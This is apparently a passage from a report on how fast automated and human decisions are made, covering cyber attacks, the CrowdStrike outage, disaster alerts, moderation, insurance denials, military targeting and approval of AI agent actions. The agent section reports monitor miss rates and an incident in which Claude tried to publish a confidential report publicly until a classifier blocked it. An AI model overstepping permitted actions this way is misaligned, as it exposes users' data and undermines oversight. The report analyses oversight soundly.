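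Blocking Slammer was also unusually safe, because almost nothing important used the same network port. Moore and colleagues warn that if the worm had used the port for ordinary web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm itself.

### How fast AI attackers work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the hardest of these networks in every completed run, without human help. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from doing this.

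Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for an earlier and easier network. No security team was trying to stop the model, and a setup mistake gave it a head start.

Five hours is much longer than a 29-minute breakout, but a breakout ends when the attacker reaches a second machine, whereas these runs ended when the whole network was compromised. A security team that noticed the attack in the first hour would have had four more hours to respond, so this result alone doesn't show that defenders need to make decisions in seconds. The price may matter more than the speed, because at $50 a run one attacker could try hundreds of networks at once. A defender with several attacks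 to investigate needs more people or more automation, even if each attack leaves hours to respond.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had become much more common since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none used a new kind of weakness. Organizations that had patched their systems and limited what they exposed to the internet were in a much better position than those that hadn't, regardless of how fast they responded.

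### Isolating a laptop or a hospital server

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that a senior NCSC official warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This is probably partly because a defender's AI may stop a business from operating if it disconnects the wrong server, while an attacker's AI can fail a hundred times with little consequence for the attacker.

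The expected-loss comparison used earlier for alarms gives a simple rule. If a wrong isolation costs C_f and leaving a real intruder connected costs C_m, isolating is worthwhile when the chance of a real intrusion is greater than:

C_f / (C_f + C_m)

The costs in this example are invented, and those for the hospital count delayed treatment as money.

| Machine | Cost of isolating it by mistake | Loss from leaving a real intruder connected | Isolate if the chance of an intrusion is above |
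|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | $200 | $50,000 | 0.4% |
| Hospital records server | $500,000 | $2,000,000 | 20% |
| The same server, with a backup ready | $20,000 | $2,000,000 | 1% |

If one in 50 intrusion alerts on an employee's laptop is real, software should isolate the laptop at once and let someone reconnect it later. The employee loses an hour or two of work at worst. A person should check the same alert before disconnecting a hospital server, because nurses may need the server to look up a patient's allergies, even though the delay gives an intruder more minutes to act.

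Software could often take a step short of full isolation, such as locking the suspicious account or cutting the server's connection to the internet while leaving it available inside the hospital. In the third row, the hospital has a working backup, so a wrong isolation does little enough harm that the hospital can act on the same weak evidence as the office. The backup also limits the damage if an attacker triggers the isolation on purpose.

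### The CrowdStrike failure of July 19, 2024

Security companies send their customers frequent updates so that the software on each computer can recognize new attacks. CrowdStrike (2024) says it does this because it needs to adapt quickly to emerging threats. On July 19, 2024, one of the company's updates crashed computers around the world.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to an update with rules for checking 21 pieces of information about activity on a computer, when the software on the computer supplied only 20. Earlier updates had accepted any value for the 21st, so the software had never looked for it. This update required a particular value, so the software tried to read past the end of the list of 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the update because it too was designed on the assumption that there would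 be 21 items.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). That is fairly quick for people diagnosing an unfamiliar fault, but TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that the update had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, including some at hospitals and airlines. Many kept crashing and restarting, so withdrawing the update protected only the computers that hadn't received it. The number of computers online didn't return to about 99% of its usual level until July 29.

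Distributing the update took minutes and repairing the damage took days, so the time to prevent the harm was before the release. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. It also let customers stay one or two versions behind, but neither safeguard applied to the rapid updates.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to a typical 1% of computers and waited two hours, which is longer than it took to find the problem and withdraw the update, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would have received the new rules two hours late.

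That delay would probably have reduced protection only slightly. According to the review, the update was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques. An earlier account, CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage*, describes the update's target as malicious activity that the company had recently observed. Even if intruders were already using the technique, they would have escaped one new check for two more hours while all the older checks kept running. CrowdStrike's staff had also spent time studying the technique and writing the rules, so two more hours would have lengthened the response only modestly.

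Two hours would be far too long against another Slammer, but people writing an update would also be too slow. For an urgent threat, CrowdStrike could still test the update on a few hundred computers for ten minutes. Such a test would very likely have exposed a fault this obvious. After the failure, the company began releasing its rapid updates in stages, pausing at each one to check for problems, and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

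Organizations face a similar choice when they install patches. After AISI published its test results in December 2026, the NCSC advised organizations to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). That is much faster than the usual nine days, but it still leaves time to patch a few machines first and check that they restart.

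## Disaster warning and emergency response

A disaster warning depends on five steps. Instruments or people detect the hazard, forecasters estimate where it will strike, someone decides to warn, the warning reaches the public, and people move. Any of these steps can use up the time available.

| Hazard | Time from first usable sign to harm | Where most of the delay tends to arise |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Seconds, rarely more than a minute | Detection and delivery |
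| Tsunami | Minutes from a nearby fault, hours from across an ocean | Deciding whom to evacuate, and moving them |
| Flash flood | Minutes to hours | Getting the warning to someone who will act on it |
| Wildfire near homes | Minutes to hours | Finding out where the fire is going, and moving people |

Only earthquakes are always too fast for an official to decide whether to warn.

### Seconds before an earthquake

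An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave. The P-wave travels at about 6 kilometers per second and is usually weak. The slower S-wave, at about 3.5 kilometers per second, does more damage. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* describes how sensors near the epicenter detect the P-wave and send data to computers, which alert people farther away before the S-wave arrives.

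A building with only its own sensor would get 12 seconds between the two waves for every 100 kilometers from the epicenter. A network can do better because its nearest sensor may be much closer to the epicenter, and its messages travel far faster than either wave. Suppose the P-wave takes 3 seconds to reach enough sensors, the computers need 4 seconds, and phones receive the alert 3 seconds later (invented but plausible delays). At a distance of D kilometers, the warning in seconds is then:

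warning time = D / 3.5 − 10

| Distance from epicenter | S-wave arrives after | Warning on a phone | Warning for a machine that gets the signal directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 6 s | None | None |
| 50 km | 14 s | 4 s | 7 s |
| 100 km | 29 s | 19 s | 22 s |
| 200 km | 57 s | 47 s | 50 s |

Nobody within 35 kilometers of the earthquake's epicenter gets a phone warning before the shaking starts, although the shaking is usually strongest there. If an official took another ten seconds to approve the alert, that radius would double to 70 kilometers and the area without a warning would quadruple. Even a few seconds of warning can give people time to get under a table.

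When a sensor detects a dangerous earthquake, Japan's bullet train system automatically cuts power to the line, which triggers the trains' emergency brakes. A false activation mostly just delays passengers. A train traveling at 270 kilometers per hour that slows by 1 meter per second each second needs 75 seconds to stop, but the first ten seconds of braking remove a quarter of its kinetic energy. In the March 2011 earthquake, a sensor on the coast triggered the brakes before the strong shaking arrived, and no bullet train carrying passengers derailed. In 2004, a train much closer to an earthquake's epicenter derailed, but nobody died.

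In December 2024, a magnitude-7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino in northern California was a major test of ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey (USGS) warning system for the West Coast. In *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*, Lux, Saunders and colleagues (2026) calculated that the maximum possible warning before potentially damaging shaking ranged from 5 to 55 seconds, depending on location. They judged the alerts useful, but called for better location estimates for offshore earthquakes and better handling of false triggers.

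Those are upper limits because alerts can reach phones late. In *Quantitative evaluations of earthquake early warning performance*, Saunders and Wald (2025) used surveys of people who had felt earthquakes. Many respondents reported late alerts, missed alerts or less warning than the system's timing implied, which suggests that delivery delays are large and vary widely.

Between October 2019 and September 2023, ShakeAlert sent 41 public alerts for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or greater and missed 12, according to the Congressional Research Service. On December 4, 2025, it sent phones an alert for a magnitude-5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. The USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) attributes the false alert to a combination of problems, including one with data from five seismometers.

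A needless earthquake alert does little harm if people only duck under tables. A factory that shuts down a furnace on the same signal may lose a day's production, so it should wait for stronger evidence or a higher predicted intensity.

### An hour before a tsunami

In deep water, a tsunami travels at roughly √(g × depth). At a depth of 4,000 meters, that is about 710 kilometers per hour, so a wave takes more than eight hours to travel 6,000 kilometers. A wave from a fault just offshore can arrive within minutes, so people on the beach have to treat the earthquake's shaking as the warning.

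The Cape Mendocino earthquake also led to a tsunami warning for San Francisco Bay. The earthquake struck at 10:44 a.m., and the national warning followed within minutes. In Berkeley, evacuation orders had reached the public by 11:45, about 30 minutes before the tsunami's expected arrival (City of Berkeley, 2025). Detecting the earthquake and issuing the national warning therefore took minutes, while deciding whom to evacuate and telling them took most of the first hour. Forecasters canceled the warning shortly before noon, and no damaging wave came.

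### The Texas flood of July 4, 2025

Before dawn on July 4, 2025, the Guadalupe River flooded camps and homes in the Texas Hill Country. The region's floods killed more than 130 people, most of them in Kerr County, according to KERA News' *Report heading to Texas leaders cites Camp Mystic emergency planning failures* (2026). The dead included 27 children and counselors from Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp, as KSAT's *Flood timeline* (2025) recounts.

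The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that the National Weather Service issued a flood watch on July 3, meaning flooding was possible, and increasingly urgent warnings from 1:14 a.m. on July 4. The flood had already hit Camp Mystic by the time the county's emergency coordinator woke at around 5:30, after his counterpart in the city of Kerrville phoned the coordinator's wife.

The 1:14 warning therefore took more than four hours to reach the official responsible for acting on it. He was asleep when it was issued, and he would still have been asleep if software had produced it ten minutes sooner.

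Investigators for the Texas legislature found that Camp Mystic officials had ample time to evacuate, according to the Miami Herald. But counselors had no way to reach the camp's owners during the flood. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that lawmakers had already passed laws to address every other deficiency in the investigators' report and promised to take up this one in January 2027.

### The Eaton fire

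The Eaton fire started at about 6:15 p.m. on January 7, 2025, in the mountains above Altadena, an unincorporated community near Los Angeles. By 9 p.m. the county had ordered people to leave areas of Altadena east of Lake Avenue. People west of it got no evacuation order until 3:25 a.m. Nineteen people died in the fire, 18 of them in west Altadena, according to Toohey, Castleman and Fry (2025), in *Officials knew west Altadena at risk hours earlier*.

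Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026) gives enough times to measure the links in the chain:

| Link | From | To | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the threat | 12:55 a.m., first confirmed house fire west of Lake Avenue | 2:18 a.m., commanders hear that the fire is moving west | 83 |
| Choosing zones and passing them on | 2:18 | About 3:00 | 42 |
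| Preparing and sending the alerts | About 3:00 | 3:25 | 25 |
| People leaving before the fire front crosses Lake Avenue | 3:25 | 5:13 | 108 |

The wind carried burning embers far ahead of the front, so some residents did not have the 108 minutes to leave that these figures suggest. At 2:33 a police officer reported that a whole block of Monterosa Drive, west of Lake Avenue, was on fire. The evacuation order for that block went out 52 minutes later.

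The state auditor used a better measure, the fire's distance when each alert went out. All 19 deaths occurred in nine groups of evacuation zones where people received alerts only when the fire was within half a mile or had already arrived, according to *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026). This doesn't prove that earlier alerts would have saved those people, because places where the fire moved fastest would tend to have both late alerts and more deaths.

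Citygate, a consulting firm the county hired at its fire department's request, concluded that commanders were not at fault for ordering the evacuation when they did. They had little information. High winds had grounded all aircraft at 6:45 p.m. Shortly before 1 a.m., the officer directing firefighters in the field could see only 50 to 75 yards through the smoke, while the fire burned on a ridge 1,200 feet above. In the next hour, crews dealt with about 30 building fires, or one every two minutes.

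However, that judgment is based on what the commanders knew. A sheriff's deputy had reported the 12:55 house fire, but no one connected that report with the others. Toohey and colleagues also describe a state-commissioned timeline showing that the fire was moving toward west Altadena earlier than officials had believed. Citygate itself recommends assigning one specialist solely to follow the fire and tell commanders when their strategy is failing.

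Firefighters in the field recall suggesting by phone, shortly before midnight, that the county evacuate the foothills as far west as La Cañada, which would have included west Altadena. Commanders don't recall this. An amendment to McChrystal Group's review for the county, *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), reports that text messages sent just after the call named only two zones, both in Sierra Madre, east of Altadena, and both already under evacuation orders. The texts weaken the firefighters' account but don't show what anyone said during the call.

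If commanders had started work on the orders after that 11:24 p.m. call and taken the same 67 minutes, people west of Lake Avenue would have received them at 12:31 a.m., before the first confirmed house fire there. If they had started after the 12:55 fire, the orders would have gone out at 2:02. Sending alerts instantly once the zones reached the operations center would have saved only 25 minutes.

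### Getting the message out and getting people out

Some methods of delivering warnings are inherently slow. Sonoma County's *2024 Alert and Warning Exercise After Action Report* describes a test in which a phone system took nine minutes to start calling 30,590 contacts in a California town and another 19 to finish, partly because a scheduled test has lower priority than an emergency. Wireless Emergency Alerts are faster because cell towers broadcast them to all compatible phones in an area at once. But they don't reach phones that are off or out of range, and the auditor found that four zones in the Eaton and Palisades fires never received such alerts for their evacuation orders.

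People who receive an evacuation order don't always leave. According to a summary of McChrystal Group's review from Los Angeles County, some thought they could put out the flames with garden hoses, and the phrase "The fire is moving east" spread on social media and reassured people in the west. Others could not leave quickly. The evacuation of a retirement home two blocks west of Lake Avenue began at 4 a.m. and took several hours because many residents needed help down the stairs.

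Traffic engineers call the time needed to empty an area its *clearance time*. A rough estimate is:

clearance time = time to get ready + (number of cars / cars per hour the roads can carry) + driving time

Suppose 6,000 cars have to leave by roads that can carry 2,000 an hour, people need 30 minutes to get ready, and the drive takes 15 minutes (all invented figures). The last car gets out 3 hours and 45 minutes after the alert. Sending the alert five minutes sooner would save only those five minutes, whereas opening a road that carries another 2,000 cars an hour would save an hour and a half.

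Ordering more people to leave can also slow down those in the most danger. The road can carry the 1,000 cars nearest the fire in 30 minutes if they go first, but some of them may wait for hours in traffic if everyone leaves together. Early in the Eaton fire, commanders and nearby cities debated how many people to move and when. They had good reason to, but such discussions take time.

### When agencies can't talk to each other

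A lack of common radio frequencies delayed evacuations during the 1991 Oakland Hills fire, which killed 25 people, according to LAist, a Los Angeles news organization. California then passed a law to overhaul how agencies work together, but LAist reports that official reviews of the 2018 Woolsey fire and the 2025 fires found similar problems, including poor communication between departments, a lack of shared technology and unclear messages to the public. In Texas, witnesses told lawmakers about trouble getting rescuers onto the same radio channel, according to The Texas Tribune's *Plans for flood warning system floundered before Hill Country floods* (2025).

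Unclear authority also causes delay. McChrystal Group recommended that Los Angeles County rewrite its policies and county code to make clear who decides on evacuation warnings and orders, according to the county's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports*. During the Eaton fire, fire commanders chose the zones, an emergency office representative relayed them, and staff in another building prepared and sent the alerts. Software could have let the commanders mark zones on a shared map and send the alerts themselves, but only if the rules allowed it.

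These reviews identify weaknesses more reliably than they measure their effects. Almost every large disaster involves a radio problem, and investigators rarely study disasters in which agencies communicated just as badly but everyone got out. How long each step took is stronger evidence. In Los Angeles, 67 minutes passed between recognizing the threat and warning people.

### The false missile alert in Hawaii

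At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a ballistic missile warning to phones across the state. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* reports that the employee could send the alert without confirmation from a second officer.

The agency knew almost at once that the alert was false. MPR News (2018) and Civil Beat (2018) report what happened next:

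| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:09 | The agency tells the governor that the alert was false |
| 8:12 | Officials cancel the alert, which stops further transmissions but doesn't correct those already sent |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on Twitter and Facebook that there is no threat |
| 8:24 | The governor shares the post, having not known his Twitter password |
| 8:26 | Officials call FEMA, the federal emergency agency, and get no answer |
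| 8:30 | They reach FEMA, which helps them issue a correction |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out to phones and broadcasters |

The agency took 38 minutes to correct the false alert, and it knew about the mistake for at least 36 of them. A missile from North Korea would have arrived in about 20 minutes, so many people would have worked out that the alert was false before the correction reached them.

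A missile's short flight time justifies sending a warning quickly, but a second officer could have checked the Hawaii alert in seconds, and preparing a correction in advance would not have slowed the warning. Hawaii's emergency management agency had no plan for retracting an alert. According to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*, the Federal Communications Commission concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it.

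A later mistake shows that corrections can be much faster. On January 9, 2025, an evacuation alert meant for part of Los Angeles County went to nearly 10 million people. The software's maker said a retraction went out within three minutes, according to a letter from Rep. Robert Garcia's office (2025).

### What AI forecasts can add

AI can give people more time to respond by detecting a hazard earlier or forecasting it further ahead. In 2024, Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their AI model predicted extreme river floods five days ahead about as reliably as a leading global system estimated them on the day. The model also works on rivers without gauges, where it can add days of warning for people who may previously have had no forecast.

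In Kerr County, a faster warning would have helped little because the existing one came hours before anyone in charge used it. A more specific forecast might have helped more. "Flooding is possible" is easy to ignore, but a camp told at 8 p.m. that the river would probably reach its cabins that night could have moved the children before bedtime. Such forecasts are harder to make for flash floods than for large rivers, because flash flooding depends on where a storm stalls over the next few hours.

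AI cameras that spot smoke would have helped little in the Eaton fire, since the county had sent its first advisory about half an hour after the fire started. Models that predict a fire's spread would also have worked poorly. Citygate points out that these models cover burning vegetation but not buildings, and need correcting with regular observations, which the grounded aircraft could not provide.

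Satellites can observe a fire when aircraft can't fly. FireGuard, a National Guard program, maps fires from satellite heat images roughly every 15 to 45 minutes. Its map for 1:34 a.m. showed the fire moving down into the canyon above northern Altadena, 44 minutes before the commanders recognized the threat. If they had received that map at once and understood it, they could have issued the orders at 2:41 instead of 3:25. The Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026) reports that the department has since adopted FireGuard and is testing another satellite service that can track embers. These tools shorten the slowest step that night, but only if somebody is watching the maps.

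### Automatic alerts and false alarms

A county could let a river gauge set off sirens whenever the water passes a chosen height. No one would have to be awake or take responsibility for waking thousands of people at 3 a.m. The river authority in Kerr County had worked on a new flood warning system for years, but the plans stalled before the flood.

A simple rule might also have helped in Altadena. At 9 p.m. on the night of the fire, the county ordered people to leave two zones just east of Lake Avenue. If each evacuation order had automatically sent an optional evacuation warning to neighboring zones, people across the street would have been warned more than six hours before they were ordered to leave. The rule would have required no aircraft, satellite or forecast. According to Citygate, such warnings were not county policy at the time, though officials sometimes sent them.

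The usual objection to automatic alerts is that they would go off so often that people would stop listening, but the evidence for this is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. But in a 2019 study, Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found that the local false alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. People may also be more forgiving of a siren when the river did rise than of an alert for an earthquake that never happened.

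Counties can avoid much of this problem by using different thresholds for different people. A low threshold could trigger phone calls to the emergency coordinator and the camps along the river, repeated until someone answers. A higher one could sound the public sirens. Ten false alarms a year at the low threshold might then wake a few people, but would not set off the sirens.

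## Decisions automated because of volume and cost

A county's emergency coordinator may have to judge a dozen flood warnings a year, while a large social media company has to judge millions of posts a day. Most of these posts could wait an hour, but the company leaves many of the decisions to software because it would otherwise have to hire thousands more people.

### How volume turns into delay

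Suppose an organization has to make one million decisions a day and a person needs 30 seconds for each. That is about 8,300 hours of work. If reviewers each manage six productive hours a day, the organization needs about 1,400 of them, whether each decision is due in a minute or a month. It can cut that number by having them spend less time on each case:

| Time per decision | Hours of work per million decisions | Reviewers needed |
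|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 167,000 | 27,800 |
| 30 seconds | 8,300 | 1,400 |
| 20 seconds | 5,600 | 930 |
| 1.2 seconds | 330 | 56 |

With too few reviewers, cases pile up. If cases arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard formula gives the average time from a case's arrival to its decision:

waiting time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

The service rate is the number of cases the reviewer can handle in an hour. A reviewer who averages 30 seconds per case has a service rate of 120.

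| Cases arriving per hour | Average time until a decision |
|---|---|
| 60 | 1 minute |
| 90 | 2 minutes |
| 114 | 10 minutes |
| 119 | 1 hour |

The reviewer works at the same speed in every row, but at 114 cases an hour they are busy 95% of the time and have little time to catch up after a burst of cases. At 120 or more an hour, the backlog keeps growing.

A second reviewer sharing the queue would cut the average delay from 10 minutes to 39 seconds. Sending fewer cases would also shorten it. The delay depends on staffing and caseload rather than a physical deadline, but it can make people miss one. If a security alert needs an answer within five minutes and the queue takes ten, the team will usually be too late, even though an analyst needs only 30 seconds per alert.

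### Content moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict something, and to send that statement to a public database. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over six months in 2026, or about 21 million a day. Platforms labeled 43% of the decisions as fully automated. If people spent 30 seconds on each decision, the platforms would need about 29,000 reviewers at work every day.

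Most of these decisions have little to do with speech. According to Maynard, Google Shopping accounts for the large majority of statements in the database, almost all of them about product listings that don't belong on the marketplace. A seller may lose money when a listing disappears, but few such decisions are urgent.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the eight largest social media platforms, which sent the database 630 million statements in the second half of 2025, about 3.4 million a day. TikTok labeled most of its decisions as fully automated. X labeled almost none of its decisions that way, although it often acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram labeled none as fully automated, but their own published reports described extensive automation. The 43% figure therefore reflects how companies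 fill in the form as much as whether people or machines make the decisions.

Some posts need a fast response because they can do more harm with every minute they stay up, such as a live video of a shooting or a link to a scam. Software can hide such a post at once and let a person confirm the decision later. Most other posts could wait for a person to review them if the company hired enough reviewers.

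### Card payments

When a customer taps a card, the bank's software compares the payment with the customer's usual spending and accepts or declines it within a second or two. A person couldn't study the account in that time. The deadline is short because customers and shops dislike waiting, but it could be longer, as it was when shop assistants telephoned the card company to get approval for large purchases while the customer waited.

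A longer deadline would not solve the problem of volume. In a hypothetical example, a bank that handles 5 million card payments a day would need about 6,900 reviewers to spend 30 seconds on each payment. If software accepted 99.5% of payments and sent the rest to people, 35 reviewers could handle them. Shoppers making unusual purchases would have to wait for a reviewer, and some would leave without buying.

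Banks can avoid much of that wait by asking the cardholder to confirm a suspicious payment on their phone. The cardholder already knows whether they are buying a television, so they can answer in seconds. Online shops have more time because they can hold a suspicious order for a few hours before shipping it.

### Insurance denials at Cigna

Card issuers have a reason to decide quickly, because a shopper who has to wait can use another card. An insurer deciding whether to pay for a test has less reason to hurry or to take care, because the patient has already had the test.

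Cigna's doctors used the PXDX system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that denying 50 claims took ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. Another doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Reviewing each of those claims for ten minutes would have taken about 60 times the hours a full-time doctor works in two months.

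ProPublica also explains why a slower review made little financial sense for Cigna. Normally a nurse screens a claim and a doctor reviews it, which former executives said can cost a few hundred dollars per denial. The tests on the PXDX list typically cost about as much, so it had been cheaper to pay for them. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its officials estimated that Cigna would then deny 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. If each denial had required a $200 review, Cigna would have lost money by denying these claims.

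In a fuller reply to the reporting, Cigna describes PXDX as simple code-matching software that doesn't use artificial intelligence and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says that 94% of the claims are paid automatically and that medical directors review those whose codes don't match. It also says that a physician can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, and that the savings go to its clients, such as employers.

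The 94% figure supports Cigna's argument that PXDX speeds up payments. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, the software paid about 4.7 million claims in the same two months. But Cigna could have kept those fast payments and still had doctors read patients' files before denying their claims. Its claim that doctors review the mismatches is hard to reconcile with 1.2 seconds per case.

Cigna's policies indicated that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Patients sued, saying an algorithm had decided instead. In a preliminary ruling in 2025, a federal court in California let some of their claims proceed, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*. The court rejected Cigna's argument that it could interpret the plans to allow decisions by algorithm. In August 2026 the two sides asked for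 more time to gather evidence, in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under their proposed schedule, they would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can be a class action.

### Target approval in Gaza

In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. One source said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" (excerpted in Longreads, 2024). The source reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to check that the target was male. Before the war, such killings had required a thorough assessment showing that the target was a senior Hamas operative, according to Fortune (2024).

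+972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* adds that officers knew Lavender misidentified about 10% of its targets. Checking that a target is male would catch only mistakes where the system had marked a woman.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It told the Guardian that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

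+972's account is hard for outsiders to check because it relies on six unnamed intelligence officers. But the military's response doesn't rule out 20-second examinations, because it describes the independent examination its rules require without giving the time analysts actually spent.

If the list had 30,000 names, checking them all at 20 seconds each would take 167 hours of work. At an hour each, it would take 100 analysts about 50 working days. The army might have had only a short time to strike a person at home before he left, but analysts could have examined whether he was a militant before anyone began tracking him. The time they needed depended mostly on staffing and on how quickly commanders wanted new targets.

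A longer review would not have prevented every civilian death. According to +972 Magazine, commanders had also loosened the criteria for choosing targets and accepted more civilian deaths in each strike. Analysts following those rules carefully could still have approved strikes that killed whole families.

Cigna's doctors and the officers in +972's account still had to approve decisions, but they had almost no time to judge them. This can be worse than having no approval step, because a signature makes it look as if somebody considered the case. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions.

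Similar concerns arose during the American war with Iran in 2026. The US commander said that AI tools sifted through data in seconds so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. Officers supposedly reviewed every target, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, which also quotes a researcher who was concerned that they might rely too much on the system. At a hearing in Washington that September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Judging whether the officers' reviews were meaningful would require knowing how many targets each officer handled and how long they spent on each.

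### How people approve an AI agent's actions

An *AI agent* is an AI system that can act through tools, such as by running computer commands or sending email. Many agents ask the user for permission before they act, so a programmer using one may have to make dozens or hundreds of small decisions a day.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requested actions are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether people notice the harmful ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that had no real effect if approved. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a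 decline that resembles the loss of vigilance in people who watch for rare signals.

Anthropic compared the testers with its "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier checks each action. The classifier blocked 89.0% of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the commands it missed, and neither caught the other 110. Using both checks would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

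Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when users let it work longer without interruption. The testers also risked little, because they were working in a test environment. Programmers might be more careful with their own files, but they would have to be several times more careful to match the classifier. Many also seem not to want to review permission requests, since about a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them.

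Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The most experienced users let the agent run without any approvals in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns versus 5% for new users.

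Experienced users are therefore moving from human approval to human veto. This can work well for programming, where people can test the result and usually restore an earlier version. But a veto protects users only while they are watching, and someone who leaves an agent running for hours is probably doing something else.

### What would be lost if only the consequential actions waited

Anthropic had its Claude model classify almost a million actions by agents built on its models. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, which is an upper bound because Claude sometimes classified actions as having human involvement when they had none.

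Suppose an agent takes an action every ten seconds. It takes 1,000 actions in 2.8 hours, and about eight of them are irreversible. A person would need 83 minutes to approve all 1,000, even at five seconds each. Approving only the eight irreversible actions would take 16 minutes, at two minutes each.

This agent would need a decision about three times an hour. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each can handle 30 an hour, so with one agent the average wait is just over two minutes. With eight agents it is 10 minutes, and with nine it is 20. With ten agents, requests would arrive as fast as the reviewer could handle them, and the backlog would keep growing. (This assumes that agents go on with other work while they wait.)

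For most office work, a ten-minute wait for a person's approval would matter little. An agent that needed approval at midnight might have to wait until morning, but delaying an email or the deletion of an old database would rarely cause harm. The main exceptions are agents that respond to something already under way, such as an intrusion into a network. People would have to approve a limited set of actions for these agents in advance.

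Consequential actions can be hard to identify in advance. Anthropic describes an internal incident in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. A classifier blocked the upload and prompted the user to decide what to do. Uploading a file is usually harmless, but nobody can reliably take back a confidential report once strangers have copied it. A series of small steps can also do lasting damage, even if each one looks reversible.

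Asking people for approval less often wouldn't be enough to make them careful. The testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few requests. They might have done better if the request had explained what could go wrong. People seem to pay more attention to decisions they can understand, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. In another analysis of coding sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

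Some users already divide the work this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who often runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when necessary. When the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he reads each review first. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Cursor, another coding software company, also uses a classifier, which blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. The agent can often find a safer way to continue, so only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user, according to Cursor. With so few interruptions, users could give each request much more attention, but the low rate doesn't show that the classifier blocks the right actions.

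### The case for automating to save money

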